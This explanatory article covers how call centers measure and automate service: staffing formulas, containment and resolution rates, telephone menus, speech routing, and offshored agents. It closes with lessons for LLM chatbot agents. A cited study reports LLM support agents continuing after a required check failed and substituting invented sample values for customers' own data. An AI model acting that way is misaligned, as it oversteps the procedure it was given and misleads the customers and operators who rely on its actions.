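# Lessons from decades of call-center automation for deploying chatbot agents

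## How call centers work and what they measure

A call center is an office, or a network of offices, whose staff answer customers' telephone calls for a company or public agency. Most now also handle email and chat, so the industry often calls them contact centers. The people who take the calls are called agents. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003), a review of research on how call centers run, cites an estimate that the United States had 1.55 million agents in 1999, more than 1.4% of private-sector employment.

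Companies have tried for decades to do this work with fewer or lower-paid people. Telephone menus came first. These interactive voice response (IVR) systems handle or route calls by keypad or speech, without a person. Offshoring moved the remaining calls to staff in lower-wage countries. Scripted chatbots then brought the menu to websites, and in the 2020s companies began to deploy agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. Four kinds of failure recur across these efforts. Customers lose money or go without help they need. Companies mislead them about whom they are talking to or what the company will do. Handoffs from machine to person break down. Managers reward staff and systems for ending a contact even when the customer's problem remains unsolved.

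### One call, from dialing to hanging up

A customer who calls an airline to change a flight hears a busy signal if every line into the center is in use. Otherwise, the interactive voice response (IVR) system answers and plays a recorded menu. Someone who only wants to know whether a flight is on time can press a key, hear the answer and hang up. According to Gans and colleagues, about 80% of calls in many banking call centers of the early 2000s began and ended in the IVR.

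Our customer needs a person, so the IVR passes her to an automatic call distributor, a switch that matches callers with agents by language, type of request and skill. If no suitable agent is free, she waits in a queue. Some callers hang up while waiting, which the industry calls abandonment. The rest reach a first-level agent, who can see the customer's record and settle common requests. After the call, the agent may spend another minute or two on wrap-up, such as updating the customer's record.

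When a first-level agent lacks the knowledge or authority to handle a request, the agent escalates the call to a specialist or supervisor, just as the IVR escalated it to the agent. In a warm transfer, the agent passes on the case history so that the customer doesn't have to start again, as she would in a cold transfer.

Some callers call again after hanging up. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013) uses call records to separate fresh calls from redials, made by people who gave up in the queue, and reconnects, made by people who had already got through once. A center that doesn't link calls to callers will count redials and reconnects as new demand. A chat follows the same path as a call, with a bot in place of the menu, but nobody hangs up a chat, so the center has to choose how long a silence must last before it treats the conversation as over.

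### Why the wage bill drives automation

Gans and colleagues report that agents' pay makes up 60–70% of a typical call center's operating costs. A center also can't save agents' idle time at nine in the morning for callers who ring at eleven. Managers therefore try to schedule just enough agents for each half hour. The standard tool for calculating how many they need is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang.

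The calculation starts from the load R, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the average length of a call in hours. A hundred calls an hour of six minutes each give R = 100 × 0.1 = 10, or ten agents' worth of uninterrupted work. Ten agents would suffice if each call arrived at the moment the last one ended. Real calls bunch together, and with only ten agents the queue in the model grows without limit. For any larger number of agents N, the probability that a caller has to wait is

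C = B / (A + B),

where A is the sum of Rᵐ/m! for every m from 0 to N − 1, and B = (Rᴺ/N!) × N/(N − R). With S for the average length of a call and T for the target wait, the share of callers whom agents answer within T is

1 − C × e^(−(N − R)T/S).

A common target is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. The table shows the formula's results for a center before and after it automates some of its calls.

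| Calls per hour | Minutes per call | Agents | Answered within 20 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 11 | 35% | 246 seconds |
| 100 | 6 | 13 | 76% | 34 seconds |
| 100 | 6 | 14 | 86% | 16 seconds |
| 70 | 6 | 9 | 66% | 69 seconds |
| 70 | 6 | 10 | 81% | 27 seconds |
| 75 | 6 | 10 | 73% | 44 seconds |
| 75 | 6 | 11 | 86% | 18 seconds |
| 70 | 7 | 11 | 76% | 40 seconds |
| 70 | 7 | 12 | 87% | 17 seconds |

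The center needs 14 agents for 100 calls an hour and ten for 70, so a menu that keeps 30 calls an hour from reaching agents saves four agents' wages for every hour the center is open. The median US wage for the job was $19.08 an hour in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, and employers pay benefits on top of that.

The lower rows of the table show how the saving shrinks. If five of the 30 diverted callers can't resolve their problem through the menu and call back insisting on a person, agents face 75 calls an hour and the center needs an eleventh agent. The saving also shrinks if the menu works perfectly but takes the easy calls, as menus tend to. If the 30 calls it removes would have lasted under four minutes each, the remaining 70 average seven minutes, and the center needs 12 agents, only two fewer than the original 14, despite automating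 30% of its calls.

Erlang C leaves out busy signals, callers who hang up while waiting, and people who call again. A later version, Erlang A, accounts for callers who hang up but assumes they never call back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of telephone access to SNAP, the US food-assistance program, finds that this assumption leads to serious understaffing. Many callers who hang up do call again, which adds work the model doesn't count.

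The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), an audit of the US Postal Service's telephone menu, puts the cost of an agent's time at $0.79 a minute and the cost of an average package-tracking call at about $5.91. In fiscal year 2020 the menu kept nearly 12 million tracking calls away from agents, which the auditors valued at close to $69 million. That figure is probably too high, because the 12 million calls include callers who hung up without an answer. The auditors also note that agents get the harder inquiries, so the calls that stayed in the menu might have been shorter than average.

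### The measures

Gans and colleagues write that call centers track three aspects of quality: how quickly customers reach an agent, whether the call solved the problem, and how the agent behaved, including whether a "smile" was audible in the voice. Recording waiting times takes almost no effort because the phone switch logs them for every call. Supervisors listened to a random sample of calls to find out whether problems were solved, and in 2003 the reviewers knew of no widespread, formal scheme for managing this aspect of quality. Much of the trouble with call-center numbers arises because waiting times are easier to measure than whether a call solved the problem.

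**Average handle time** is the total time agents spend on calls, including holds and wrap-up, divided by the number of calls they answer. It is an input to the staffing formula, so senior managers like to set targets for it; Gans and colleagues give the example of an order to cut it by five seconds. An agent who fixes a billing error in nine minutes does worse on this measure than one who ends the call in three without fixing it.

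**Average speed of answer** is the mean wait of callers who reach an agent. It leaves out callers who hang up, and when they leave, the queue also gets shorter for everyone behind them. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a result for a heavily loaded center in which losing 3.1% of callers cuts the average speed of answer from 8.8 seconds to 3.7. The average therefore means little without the abandonment rate, the share of callers who hang up before an agent answers. US tax and benefits agencies have their own variants of these measures.

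**Containment rate** is the share of contacts entering an automated system that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. People in the trade don't all define it this way. The magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025) defines containment as the percentage of calls "resolved without human intervention" and reports that companies range from 35% to 85%. The Postal Service counted every call that did not go to an agent, which gave its menu a containment rate of 78% between October 2020 and May 2021, up from 62% in fiscal year 2018. In most of the contained calls, the caller hung up before the closing thank-you message. The Postal Service did not separate callers who had what they wanted from those who had lost patience. The USPS Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency was overstating its containment rate.

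Containment also varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The postal menu contained 90% of calls from people looking for a post office and 56% of those about a change of address. For requests that needed a specialist, containment was often below 5%. The auditors counted this in the system's favor because it was sending those callers to someone who could help.

**Deflection rate** is the share of all would-be contacts that self-service of any kind keeps from reaching staff. A help page that saves a customer from calling counts toward deflection but not containment. Deflection is always partly an estimate because nobody can observe calls that people did not make.

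**Resolution rate** is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved, and **first-contact resolution** is the share solved at the first attempt. These measures come closest to what customers care about, but they are the hardest to measure because someone has to decide what "solved" means. According to TechTarget, companies usually either survey the customer or treat the matter as closed if the customer doesn't call back within a set period, such as 30 days. The second method yields an **assumed resolution**, a contact the company counts as solved because the customer left without asking for more help. Vendors that charge for each resolved conversation include versions of this rule in their price lists.

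**Repeat contact** usually means a new contact by the same customer about the same problem within a set period. Call Centre Helper's *The Difference Between Measuring Repeat Contacts and First Contact Resolution* uses a looser definition that counts every contact a customer makes in the period, even if they call on Monday about a bill and on Thursday about a new address. The length of the period matters just as much. If a customer waits a week for a promised refund and then calls again, the second call counts as a repeat contact under a 30-day rule but not under a 48-hour rule.

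A **satisfaction score** is an average, or a share of favorable answers, from a survey after the contact. The Postal Service asked callers to rate its menu from one to six. In fiscal year 2020, the survey drew about 694,000 responses from more than 90 million calls. Of those who responded, 57% were very or mostly satisfied, 26% were very dissatisfied, and nearly four in ten said the menu had not resolved their issue. The survey went only to callers who had completed a path through the menu, so it missed those who gave up partway. A score can also change while the service stays the same. When the Postal Service changed how it combined its menu survey with its survey about live agents, auditors calculated that the new method would have added almost two points to the 2020 result.

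### A thousand callers

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A thousand people call a company, and 700 of them never reach a person. The menu helps 400 of those 700, 180 give up for good, and 120 call again later.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Containment, leaving out people who call again | 580 of 1,000 | 58% |
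| Callers whose problem automation solved | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

All three figures describe the same day's calls. A manager who reports the top line has counted 300 failures as successes. Angselius Schönbeck, in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, advises companies to check how many "contained" customers call back within 48 or 72 hours. This helps, and if all 120 call back in time, the figure falls to 58%. But the check misses the 180 who gave up, because they leave no further trace in the call records. They may have paid a charge they had meant to dispute, or switched to another company. To find them, the company would have to ask them or check whether the refund, booking or correction they called about went through.

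Repeat calls can raise containment even further. If the 120 callers ring back and all get stuck in the menu again, the log will show 1,120 calls, of which 820 never reached a person. Containment will have risen to 73%, although nobody else has been helped.

These problems matter mainly because containment is also used as a target. The Postal Service aimed for 80%, and the same audit that faulted the count also said, citing the cost of agents, that "it is essential that the Postal Service maximize its containment rate." Goodhart's law, named for the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Containment is a fair guide to a menu's usefulness as long as people stay in the menu because it works. Once a manager's bonus depends on the figure, the company can raise it by teaching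 the menu to do more, which takes months of engineering, or by hiding the option to speak to a person, which takes an afternoon. If the company in the example hides that option well enough to trap another 100 callers, containment rises from 70% to 80%, but the number of people helped by automation stays at 400.

### What an LLM agent changes

A telephone menu is a tree of options that a designer has laid out in advance. A scripted chatbot lets customers type freely, but uses rules, menus or a classifier to match what they type to a prewritten reply. In both cases someone at the company wrote or approved every sentence a customer can receive. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, instead composes a new reply each time. To turn it into an agent, engineers surround it with software that *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*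 (2026) calls a harness. The harness holds standing instructions and a set of tools, which are functions the model can call, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. The model calls a tool and receives the result, repeating this until it has a final answer. An LLM agent can therefore respond to and act on a request that no designer foresaw, but it can also state a policy the company does not have or skip a step that a menu would have forced on everyone. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested LLM agents on simulated support conversations and found both skipped steps and invented values. Some agents carried on after a required check had failed, and others used a sample figure from a tool's description instead of the one the customer had given.

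These abilities do not remove the problem of measurement, though a careful company can work around much of it. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM agent with the scripted bot it was to replace in customer support for a referral program at T-Tech. Over eight days, they randomly assigned about 17,500 conversations to each system. The LLM agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the scripted bot. Because a conversation can close without solving the customer's problem, they also tracked repeat contact within 48 hours, which was 28.9% for the LLM agent and 34.1% for the scripted bot. Specialists who read a sample of the conversations found at least one error in 9.3% of the LLM agent's and 25.9% of the scripted bot's. So the gain in containment did not come from turning more people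 away, although more than a quarter of the LLM agent's contacts still led to another within two days.

An earlier trial by the same team shows why reading the conversations mattered. Two LLM agents in the trial, trained differently, closed 82.2% and 84.4% of conversations without an operator, a gap a manager might reasonably ignore. But reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the first agent's conversations and 0.9% of the second's.

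## Telephone menus and speech recognition

Each key on a push-button telephone sends its own pair of tones, and a computer can tell those pairs apart far more reliably than it can recognize speech. The first interactive voice response (IVR) systems relied on these tones. In the early 1980s, disk storage became cheap enough for a company to keep recorded messages on a computer and play whichever one matched the caller's keypress. Over the next decade, touch-tone menus spread through customer service.

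Speech recognition reached large numbers of American callers in 1992, when AT&T began to automate operator-assisted calls. Until then, an operator asked each caller how to bill the call. The new system played a recording of the question and recognized five answers: "collect," "calling card," "third number," "person to person" and "operator," which connected the caller to a human. It could pick out any of these from a longer sentence, such as "I'd like to make a collect call, please."

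A system needs to recognize only five phrases to bill a call, but people phone customer service for hundreds of reasons. In the late 1990s, researchers at AT&T led by Allen Gorin developed a system that opened with the question "How may I help you?" and routed the call based on the answer. AT&T began using it on its own customer service line in the early 2000s.

### Where a menu loses callers

At each fork in a menu, the IVR plays a list of options, waits for a tone, and moves the caller to the branch the tone selects, which may lead to another list. If no tone arrives, it usually plays the list again. At the end of a branch, it reads out information, carries out a transaction such as a payment, or puts the caller in a queue for one group of agents.

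Designers of telephone menus have to choose between long lists of options and deep trees of shorter lists. Callers forget the start of a long list by the time they reach the end, but a deep tree gives them more chances to choose wrongly. If 90% of callers choose correctly at each level, 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the right place in a three-level tree.

Some callers can't find their problem in the menu. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, an article in Speech Technology by Bernhard Suhm, a speech scientist at BBN Technologies, describes a customer who wants to disconnect her service because she can no longer afford it. If the menu includes "moving" and "other," some people in her position will choose the first and some the second. Suhm also describes a client that built a speech application in 2001 for ordering telephone directories. Fewer than 1% of the client's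 callers wanted a directory, and only 0.1% of calls got through the menu to the application.

Some callers have much more trouble than others recovering from mistakes. Human Factors International, a usability firm, describes a 2002 experiment in which L. Delude asked 22 university students and 22 older people to complete one task on each of six automated telephone systems. Of the students, 82% completed five or six of the tasks, compared with 32% of the older participants. Half of the older participants completed only one or two. Both groups had the same problems, including jargon, confusing choices and options read out too fast, but the older participants usually couldn't recover after an error. While they worked out what had gone wrong, the recording continued and they made another error.

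### Where a speech router loses callers

A speech router replaces much of the menu tree with one open question. A speech recognizer turns the caller's answer into text, using statistics about which words tend to follow which, and a classifier then picks a destination. *Speech-enabled natural language call routing* (Natarajan, Prasad and colleagues, 2002) describes this pairing in Call Director, the router that BBN sold.

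*Vector-Based Natural Language Call Routing* (1999) describes a classifier that learns from old calls, which people have transcribed and labeled with the correct destination. The software counts the words and short phrases in the calls to each destination and gives more weight to those that separate one destination from another, so "loan" might count for a lot and "help" for almost nothing. It then sends each new call to the destination whose past calls are most similar. Given perfect transcripts, the router sent 93.8% of calls to the right place, after passing 10.2% of all calls to an operator. With a speech recognizer that had a 23% error rate, the number of correctly routed calls fell by only 4%, because a few misheard words do little harm if the recognizer gets the distinguishing words right.

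Live callers are harder to route because some say nothing, unsure what the system expects, while others tell a long story. Suhm's *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces* reports a field trial that measured the losses at each step for thousands of callers to a large telecommunications company. Callers whose first answer failed heard a second prompt with examples of good answers, such as "check your balance" or "make a payment."

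| | Open question | Second prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who answered | 91% | 80% |
| Answers the software rejected as unreliable | 14% | 39% |
| Accuracy of classification | 78% | 68% |

If the accuracy figure covers only the answers that the software accepted, the system classified 61% of all callers correctly from the open question (0.91 × 0.86 × 0.78) and put 17% in the wrong category. Sixteen percent of callers went on to the second prompt, and the system routed about a fifth of them correctly, which raises the total to about 64%. A company that quotes the 78% leaves out everyone who stayed silent or gave an answer the software couldn't use.

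A router also does worst on unusual problems, because it has few past calls about them to learn from. Suhm describes a system in Speech Technology that distinguished more than 40 reasons for calling. Its classifier was right at least half the time on nearly all of the ten most common reasons, but its accuracy on rare ones could be very low. Callers may also describe a symptom that has several possible causes. "My internet isn't working" could mean a faulty installation, a service the company has not finished activating, or an unpaid bill, and no classifier can tell which from the sentence alone.

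The keypad remained better for entering numbers. According to Suhm, who advised companies to keep both methods, callers entered digits successfully 80–90% of the time by touch-tone and 60–75% by speech. The keypad also lets a caller on a crowded train enter an account number without reading it aloud.

### Following calls to the end

An IVR log stops when the call leaves the menu, and an agent's records start when the call reaches the agent. Neither can show that the menu sent a caller to the wrong department, or that an agent asked for an account number the caller had just typed in. In a 2002 article, *A Data-Driven Methodology for Evaluating and Optimizing Call Center IVRs*, Suhm and his BBN colleague Patrick Peterson proposed solving this by recording and studying whole calls, from the first prompt to the hang-up.

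*System and method for assessing a call center*, a patent Peterson, Suhm and colleagues applied for in the same year, explains how. Software reconstructs the caller's path through the menu from the recorded prompts and tones. Transcribers then note what the caller and the agent talked about, which reveals the real reason for the call. An analyst can compare the two to see whether the menu sent the caller to the right place and which tasks it finished before an agent picked up.

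In an analysis of 3,636 calls to one center, the interactive voice response (IVR) system fully handled 2%. In another 18.7%, the caller hung up without getting anything useful. The system's containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching an agent, would therefore have been at least 20.7%, about ten times the share it fully automated.

The 2% understates what the menu did, however, because it also helped with calls that agents went on to finish. It captured the account number in 41.5% of calls, completed the routing in 14.5% and delivered information in 3.1%. To put these tasks on one scale, the researchers converted them into agents' time. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, define the benefit as

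B = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … ,

where r is the share of calls in which the IVR completed a given task and t is the time an agent would have needed for it. Capturing an account number saves an agent about 15 seconds, so doing it in 41.5% of calls saves 6.2 seconds per call on average. Reading out information saves 40 seconds, but the menu did it so seldom that it added only 1.2. The total came to 13.4 seconds per call. At a center with a million calls a year, that would free about 3,700 hours of agents' time, even though the menu settled almost nobody's problem by itself.

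Misrouting reduces the saving. A caller who reaches the wrong agent has to explain the problem, wait again and explain it to someone else. At this center, that added an average of 2.8 agent seconds per call across all calls. The recordings also showed where menus were failing. In one system, 9.6% of callers reached a section that offered another way to enter an account number, but only 14% of them managed to enter it. The rest hung up or went to a general agent.

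The same method can also check promises of future savings. Peterson and colleagues estimated the most agent time that better automation could save at this center in two ways. In a few hundred calls, they marked every task that an IVR could have done, which gave a ceiling of 30 agent seconds per call. A simpler method, based only on the reasons for calls, gave 40 seconds because it assumed that everyone with a suitable request would complete it in the menu. They considered the higher figure too optimistic, since some callers always need a person even when the menu offers the service they want.

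This accounting also has a weakness, because it counts agents' time but not callers' time. The menu gets no credit for an abandoned call, but the minutes the caller wasted don't count against it either. The patent lists warm transfers as a possible inefficiency because the first agent stays on the line until the second one answers. A company that avoided them would save a minute of wages, but the customer might have to explain the problem again.

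### Speech against the keypad

Suhm and colleagues also compared the two kinds of IVR directly, in a study that Human Factors International summarizes. They diverted a random subset of callers from a touch-tone menu to a speech router, which asked them to briefly say why they were calling. The center sent calls to eight destinations.

| | Touch-tone menu | Speech router |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 95,904 | 3,759 |
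| Responded to the first prompt | 75.1% | 88.5% |
| Average time to route a call | 35.9 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

The router was faster than the menu, even though it had to repeat its question more often. Its callers also reached more specific destinations with fewer routing errors, each of which would have added about 164 seconds. In follow-up surveys, callers preferred the router.

The difference in responses is harder to interpret. Nearly all of it comes from the 24.9% of touch-tone callers who immediately pressed zero for an agent. Regular customers may have learned that zero worked in the old menu, and the new question gave them nothing familiar to press. The evidence on accuracy is even weaker. The router identified the topic correctly 78% of the time, compared with 70–75% for the first choice in a well-designed touch-tone menu, but the touch-tone figure describes such menus in general.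 BBN also had a commercial interest in the router.

Williams and Witt (2004), who worked for Edify, another speech technology company, got less favorable results for open questions. In their comparisons, menus routed callers consistently well, while the success of open questions varied by line of business. This fits the limits of routers that Suhm describes. An open question works when most callers want one of a few things and can name it. Suhm recommends open questions chiefly for centers that take millions of calls a year and have several specialized groups of agents, because smaller centers may not recover the cost.

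Speech may also help people who struggle with menus. In Delude's experiment, participants succeeded most often on the one system that took spoken answers, although its task required more choices than all but one of the other tasks. One task on one system is weak evidence, but it suggests that remembering which number goes with which option is a large part of the difficulty.

### Getting past the menu

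Pressing zero was the simplest way to reach an agent, but Peterson and colleagues report that some callers pretended to have a rotary telephone. Rotary phones can't send tones, so a touch-tone system had to transfer their owners to an agent, and anyone who pressed nothing could be transferred too. Callers also tried to bypass systems that asked an open question. In a trial by the call-center company West, reported in Speech Technology's *Natural Language Processing The Next Steps*, 10–20% of callers at first pressed zero or stayed silent.

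Customers soon began to share ways to reach a person. The best-known collection, GetHuman, began in 2005, when the American software entrepreneur Paul English published a list covering large companies. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* quotes advice from such websites to "curse," "mumble," or "choose the option for Spanish." Mumbling can work because many speech systems transfer callers after repeatedly failing to recognize their answers. Choosing Spanish may put the caller in a shorter queue, but it makes the Spanish speakers in that queue wait longer.

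Companies can respond by making the menu less annoying. West found that fewer people tried to escape the menu when a second prompt gave an example of what to say. Peterson and colleagues suggest a speech option for callers who pretend to have rotary phones, because they think many of them are elderly, disabled or calling from a cell phone and find the keypad hard to use. According to McKinsey, one large US mobile operator announced that it was scrapping its IVR because customers found it so frustrating.

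Companies can also make it harder for callers to reach an agent. A company can read the published lists of shortcuts and make zero an invalid key, so that pressing it only repeats the options. It can also require an account number before any transfer, which may save an agent 15 seconds but blocks a caller who has lost her card. These changes inflate containment and destroy useful information. If zero still works, the company can see at which prompts callers give up on the menu and fix those prompts first.

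Respondents to the survey in *What's wrong with IVR self‐service* strongly preferred a human operator and disliked being unable to choose between a person and a menu at the start of a call. They believed companies had installed IVR more for their own benefit than for their customers'. Older respondents were more cynical. Even so, their satisfaction with a call depended mainly on how quickly it went.

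### What menus do well

That last finding is the best argument for IVR. A caller who wants a bank balance can get it faster from a recording than from an agent. The menu works at any hour and gives every caller the same answer. During a power cut, thousands of people may ring an electricity company within minutes, and no company can staff for that. McKinsey describes a US energy provider whose IVR tells callers about the outage and when to expect the power back, which settles thousands of calls a day without an agent.

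A self-service call costs 98 cents on average, less than a seventh of the cost of a call with an agent, according to ContactBabel research reported in Speech Technology's *IVR Interactions Cost Seven Times Less than Live Calls, ContactBabel Finds*. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such systems, cites a North American financial institution whose IVR fulfills more than ten million requests a year and saves about $100 million, or nearly $10 a request. The estimate holds only if every request would otherwise have gone to an agent, but some customers would surely have checked their balance less often if they had to speak to one.

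Redesigning a menu can improve it without making agents harder to reach. When the same institution rebuilt its IVR around what customers were trying to do, McKinsey reports, containment rose by 2–5% and satisfaction by 10–25% across the types of call involved. A company that only made agents harder to reach would not expect satisfaction to rise too. McKinsey's *Why IVR still matters in an AI world* makes larger claims, including a fivefold improvement in satisfaction scores and a drop of more than 10% in calls to live agents. These are a consultancy's accounts of successful projects, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

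In a more modest calculation, BBN's engineers projected that adding speech recognition to one client's IVR would raise the saving to 34 agent seconds per call, worth more than $400,000 a year. Many of the improvements they recommend need no new technology: rewording a prompt, putting common requests first, or removing a menu that callers keep looping through.

### When the system answers in speech

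By the late 2010s, companies were replacing menus with voice-based AI systems that could hold a short spoken exchange with the caller. In *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues studied one such change at a large telecommunications company. They based their comparison on the company's own introduction of the system, which served as a natural field experiment.

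Customer complaints fell, and the drop persisted in the version of the study published in 2023. For simple requests, complaints fell among both new and experienced users, but for complex ones they fell only as customers learned from experience how to use the system. The benefit was larger for older customers, women, and people who had used the old IVR heavily. The result for older customers agrees with Delude's experiment, in which older people had the most trouble with keypads.

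The effect on agents' workload is less clear. In their 2020 working paper, Wang and colleagues found that calls grew longer but saw no significant increase in demand for human service. The published version reports that both the time callers spent with the machine and their demand for human service rose temporarily. Both findings can hold if the rise was too brief to stand out in an average over the whole period. In either case, the system made customers less likely to complain before it had saved any agents' time, and a company that judged it by containment in the first few weeks might have switched it off.

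Complaints and demand for a human agent both rose when the software failed to recognize what customers said. This matters for handoffs, because a caller whose words the software has failed to recognize three times is already annoyed when an agent picks up. Complaints are a better measure of harm than containment in one way, since someone who gave up on a call can still complain about it, but they miss the many unhappy customers who never do.

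The newest voice agents, which use large language models, still make recognition errors. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) reports a test of four of them, including Grok Voice and Gemini 3.8 Live, on simulated calls designed to be difficult. They completed between 38% and 45% of the calls, at an average cost of 19 to 63 cents each. Street noise did no measurable harm, but background voices lowered the completion rate, from 38.7% to 27.4% with café chatter and to 8.6% with a television on. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it, while others stopped in the middle of their replies. Noise reduction might fix at least part of this, since some of the test setups ran without it. Customers will call from rooms with a television on, so a company that tests its voice agent only in a quiet office will miss the problem.

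## Offshored call centers and agents who hid their location

In November 2003, Dell stopped sending some business customers' technical-support calls to Bangalore, India. US companies with OptiPlex desktops or Latitude notebooks would instead reach technicians in Texas, Idaho or Tennessee. Customers had complained about thick accents and scripted responses, according to News On 6's *Amid complaints, Dell will stop using Indian tech support for corporate customers* (2003), an Associated Press story. *Attaining Superior Complaint Resolution* reports that they also had trouble reaching senior technicians.

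Network Computing reported that Dell called the move a "small process change" and declined to give a reason. In *Dell Affirms Commitment to India*, a company spokesman called reports that Dell was moving all its call centers out of the country "completely false." Support for its other products did not move. Dell may have acted on business customers' complaints first because companies that buy computers by the hundred can easily place their next order elsewhere.

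Only the complaint about accents has much to do with India. A company can just as easily give a junior technician in Texas a script and make senior technicians hard to reach, so moving the calls back to the US may do little for the customer.

### What moved abroad, and why

Many companies began sending customer service to contractors in India and the Philippines in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to destinationCRM's *Re-shoring Contact Centers*. In *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?*, Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues (2019) traced these moves at 150 large North American firms and business units between 1998 and 2006. They found that 89 outsourced back-office work, such as accounting and IT, abroad, and 32 outsourced customer service by phone or email abroad. Most of those 32 started between 2002 and 2004, after contractors had gained experience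 with IT work. Four firms ran their own customer service centers abroad, known as captive centers, and 51 used contractors within North America.

Companies moved call centers offshore mainly because pay was lower. US agents earn three to five times as much as offshore ones, according to industry benchmarks in Telangana Today (2026). If a center spends 65% of its budget on staff and cuts their pay by two-thirds, its total costs fall by 43%. Whitaker and colleagues cite research that puts the saving from outsourcing and offshoring at only 25–30%. The figures come from different years, but much of the difference in pay probably goes to contractors' profits, communications and extra supervision.

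Slower work can also reduce the saving. In one comparison that Whitaker and colleagues cite, UK agents closed ten sales a day and offshore agents closed four. An agent who earns a third as much but sells 40% as much costs only 17% less per sale.

### Scripts, time targets and authority

A manager in Texas can't walk over to an agent's desk in Bangalore, so she has to rely on written procedures and numbers. A script lists the questions to ask and the reply to give to each answer. With a script, a contractor can train new staff quickly and move them between clients, and supervisors can check recordings against it. The manager can also set a target for average handle time.

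Suppose a customer's laptop won't start, and she has already spent an evening reinstalling its software. The agent's script begins with that same step. Skipping it breaks the script, but repeating it takes half an hour and ruins his average call time. A replacement part would solve the problem, but only a senior technician can approve one, and the queue to reach one is long. The agent's safest choice is to tell her to reinstall the software again and call back if that fails. This follows the script and keeps the call short, and her next call will probably go to someone else.

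Under these rules, the agent works much like a telephone menu or a scripted chatbot. He can understand that the script doesn't fit the customer's problem, but he lacks the authority to do anything about it.

Training can make this worse. Whitaker and colleagues describe "replicate fade," in which a contractor's best staff train at the client's headquarters, then train colleagues abroad, who train others in turn. Much of the original knowledge may be lost by the time an agent takes a call. Contractors often serve several companies at once, so their agents may also know little about each one. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), a set of rules proposed by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), says that some companies don't give offshore agents adequate tools to resolve billing and service problems. It quotes a complaint that describes an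 internet provider's foreign agents as "Reading From A Script" and "No Real Help At All."

### What happened to customer satisfaction

Whitaker and colleagues measured satisfaction with the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which scores companies from 0 to 100 using interviews with 250 customers of each firm a year. No public register lists which companies offshore their work, so one of the researchers searched tens of thousands of news articles and read about 1,500–2,000 closely. The team then compared satisfaction across 1,145 combinations of firm and year, adjusting for firm size, industry concentration, the trend over time, and whether the firm made goods or sold services.

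Firms that used contractors abroad for customer service scored 1.25 points lower. Those that used contractors in North America scored 0.62 points lower, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. The researchers found no significant difference for firms with their own service centers abroad, but there were only four such firms, too few to rule one out.

A drop of 1.25 points on a 100-point scale could reflect a much larger drop among people who had called customer service. The index is based on interviews about a company's products or services as a whole, and many of the people interviewed will never have called. If one in five had called and the others' opinions didn't change, callers' scores would have fallen by more than six points on average.

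The penalty also depended on what the company sold. Manufacturers that outsourced customer service abroad scored 1.66 points lower, while service firms that did so showed no significant drop. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that people call a manufacturer mainly when something has broken, so they have less patience with a slow or unhelpful agent.

The results were different for back-office work. Firms that outsourced it abroad scored 0.92 points lower in 1998–2002, but the difference was no longer significant in 2003–2006. Service firms that ran their own back offices abroad scored about 1.5 points higher than those that didn't. Customers rarely notice where a company does its accounting, and a company that saves money by moving that work abroad can spend some of the savings on better service.

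An earlier version of the study, quoted in the blog post *Does Outsourcing affect Customer Loyalty?*, linked front-office offshoring to lower satisfaction and back-office offshoring to higher loyalty. The 2019 version attributes more of the harm to outsourcing itself. In its main results, the estimated penalty is twice as large for contractors abroad as for those at home, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether distance added to it. The researchers' claim that contractors abroad did no worse is therefore too strong.

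The method has other weaknesses. News reports miss some offshoring, although when India's technology industry association, Nasscom, checked the researchers' records for 2005, it agreed with them on 80% of firms. A company that sent its call center abroad to save money may also have cut costs on its products in the same year, which would have made its customers less satisfied even without the offshoring.

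### Accent, distance or authority

Foreign accents and distance don't seem to explain the whole penalty, since the results lean toward it affecting companies that used contractors in North America more than companies with their own centers abroad. Whitaker and colleagues also cite a study by Bharadwaj and Roggeveen in which customers of company-owned offshore centers rated agents' problem-solving higher than customers of offshore contractors did. Both groups of agents worked abroad, so the difference probably came from how well they knew the company and what it allowed them to do.

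Language still causes some failures. One customer told the FCC that they had spent three hours trying to order a phone from Verizon and failed because of a language barrier. But customers can notice an accent and still understand the agent, and according to research that Whitaker and colleagues cite, they don't automatically assume that an agent with an accent is less competent.

Some customers object to offshoring even when the service is good. destinationCRM's *Quality Care May Not Be Enough for Offshore Contact Centers* describes two surveys in which some people disliked offshore support because of bad service, but many disliked it because of its location. In one survey, more than 85% of respondents said their latest call had met or exceeded their expectations. Sharma (2012), in *Offshore outsourcing of customer services*, links American customers' ethnocentrism (a preference for their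 own country) to how they perceive service from Indian agents. A low satisfaction score for an offshore center can therefore include disapproval unrelated to whether the agent solved the problem.

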